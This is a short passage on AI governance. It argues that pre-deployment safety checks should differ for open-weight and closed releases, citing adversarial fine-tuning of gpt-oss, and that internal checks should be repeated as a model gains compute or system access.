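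Checks before internal use should be the same whether or not the developer plans to publish the weights, because the plan does not affect what the model might do inside the company. Checks before release should depend on whether the weights will be published. For a closed release, testers can give some credit to filters, monitoring and the power to withdraw the model. For an open release, they should fine-tune the model as an attacker would, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. OpenAI's 2025 framework treats publishing the weights of an existing model as a change that can require a new assessment.

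A model might pass the checks for limited internal use and fail those for release. The developer would then need to repeat the internal checks as it gave the model more work, more computing power or more access to its systems, since each could increase the risk even without a release.
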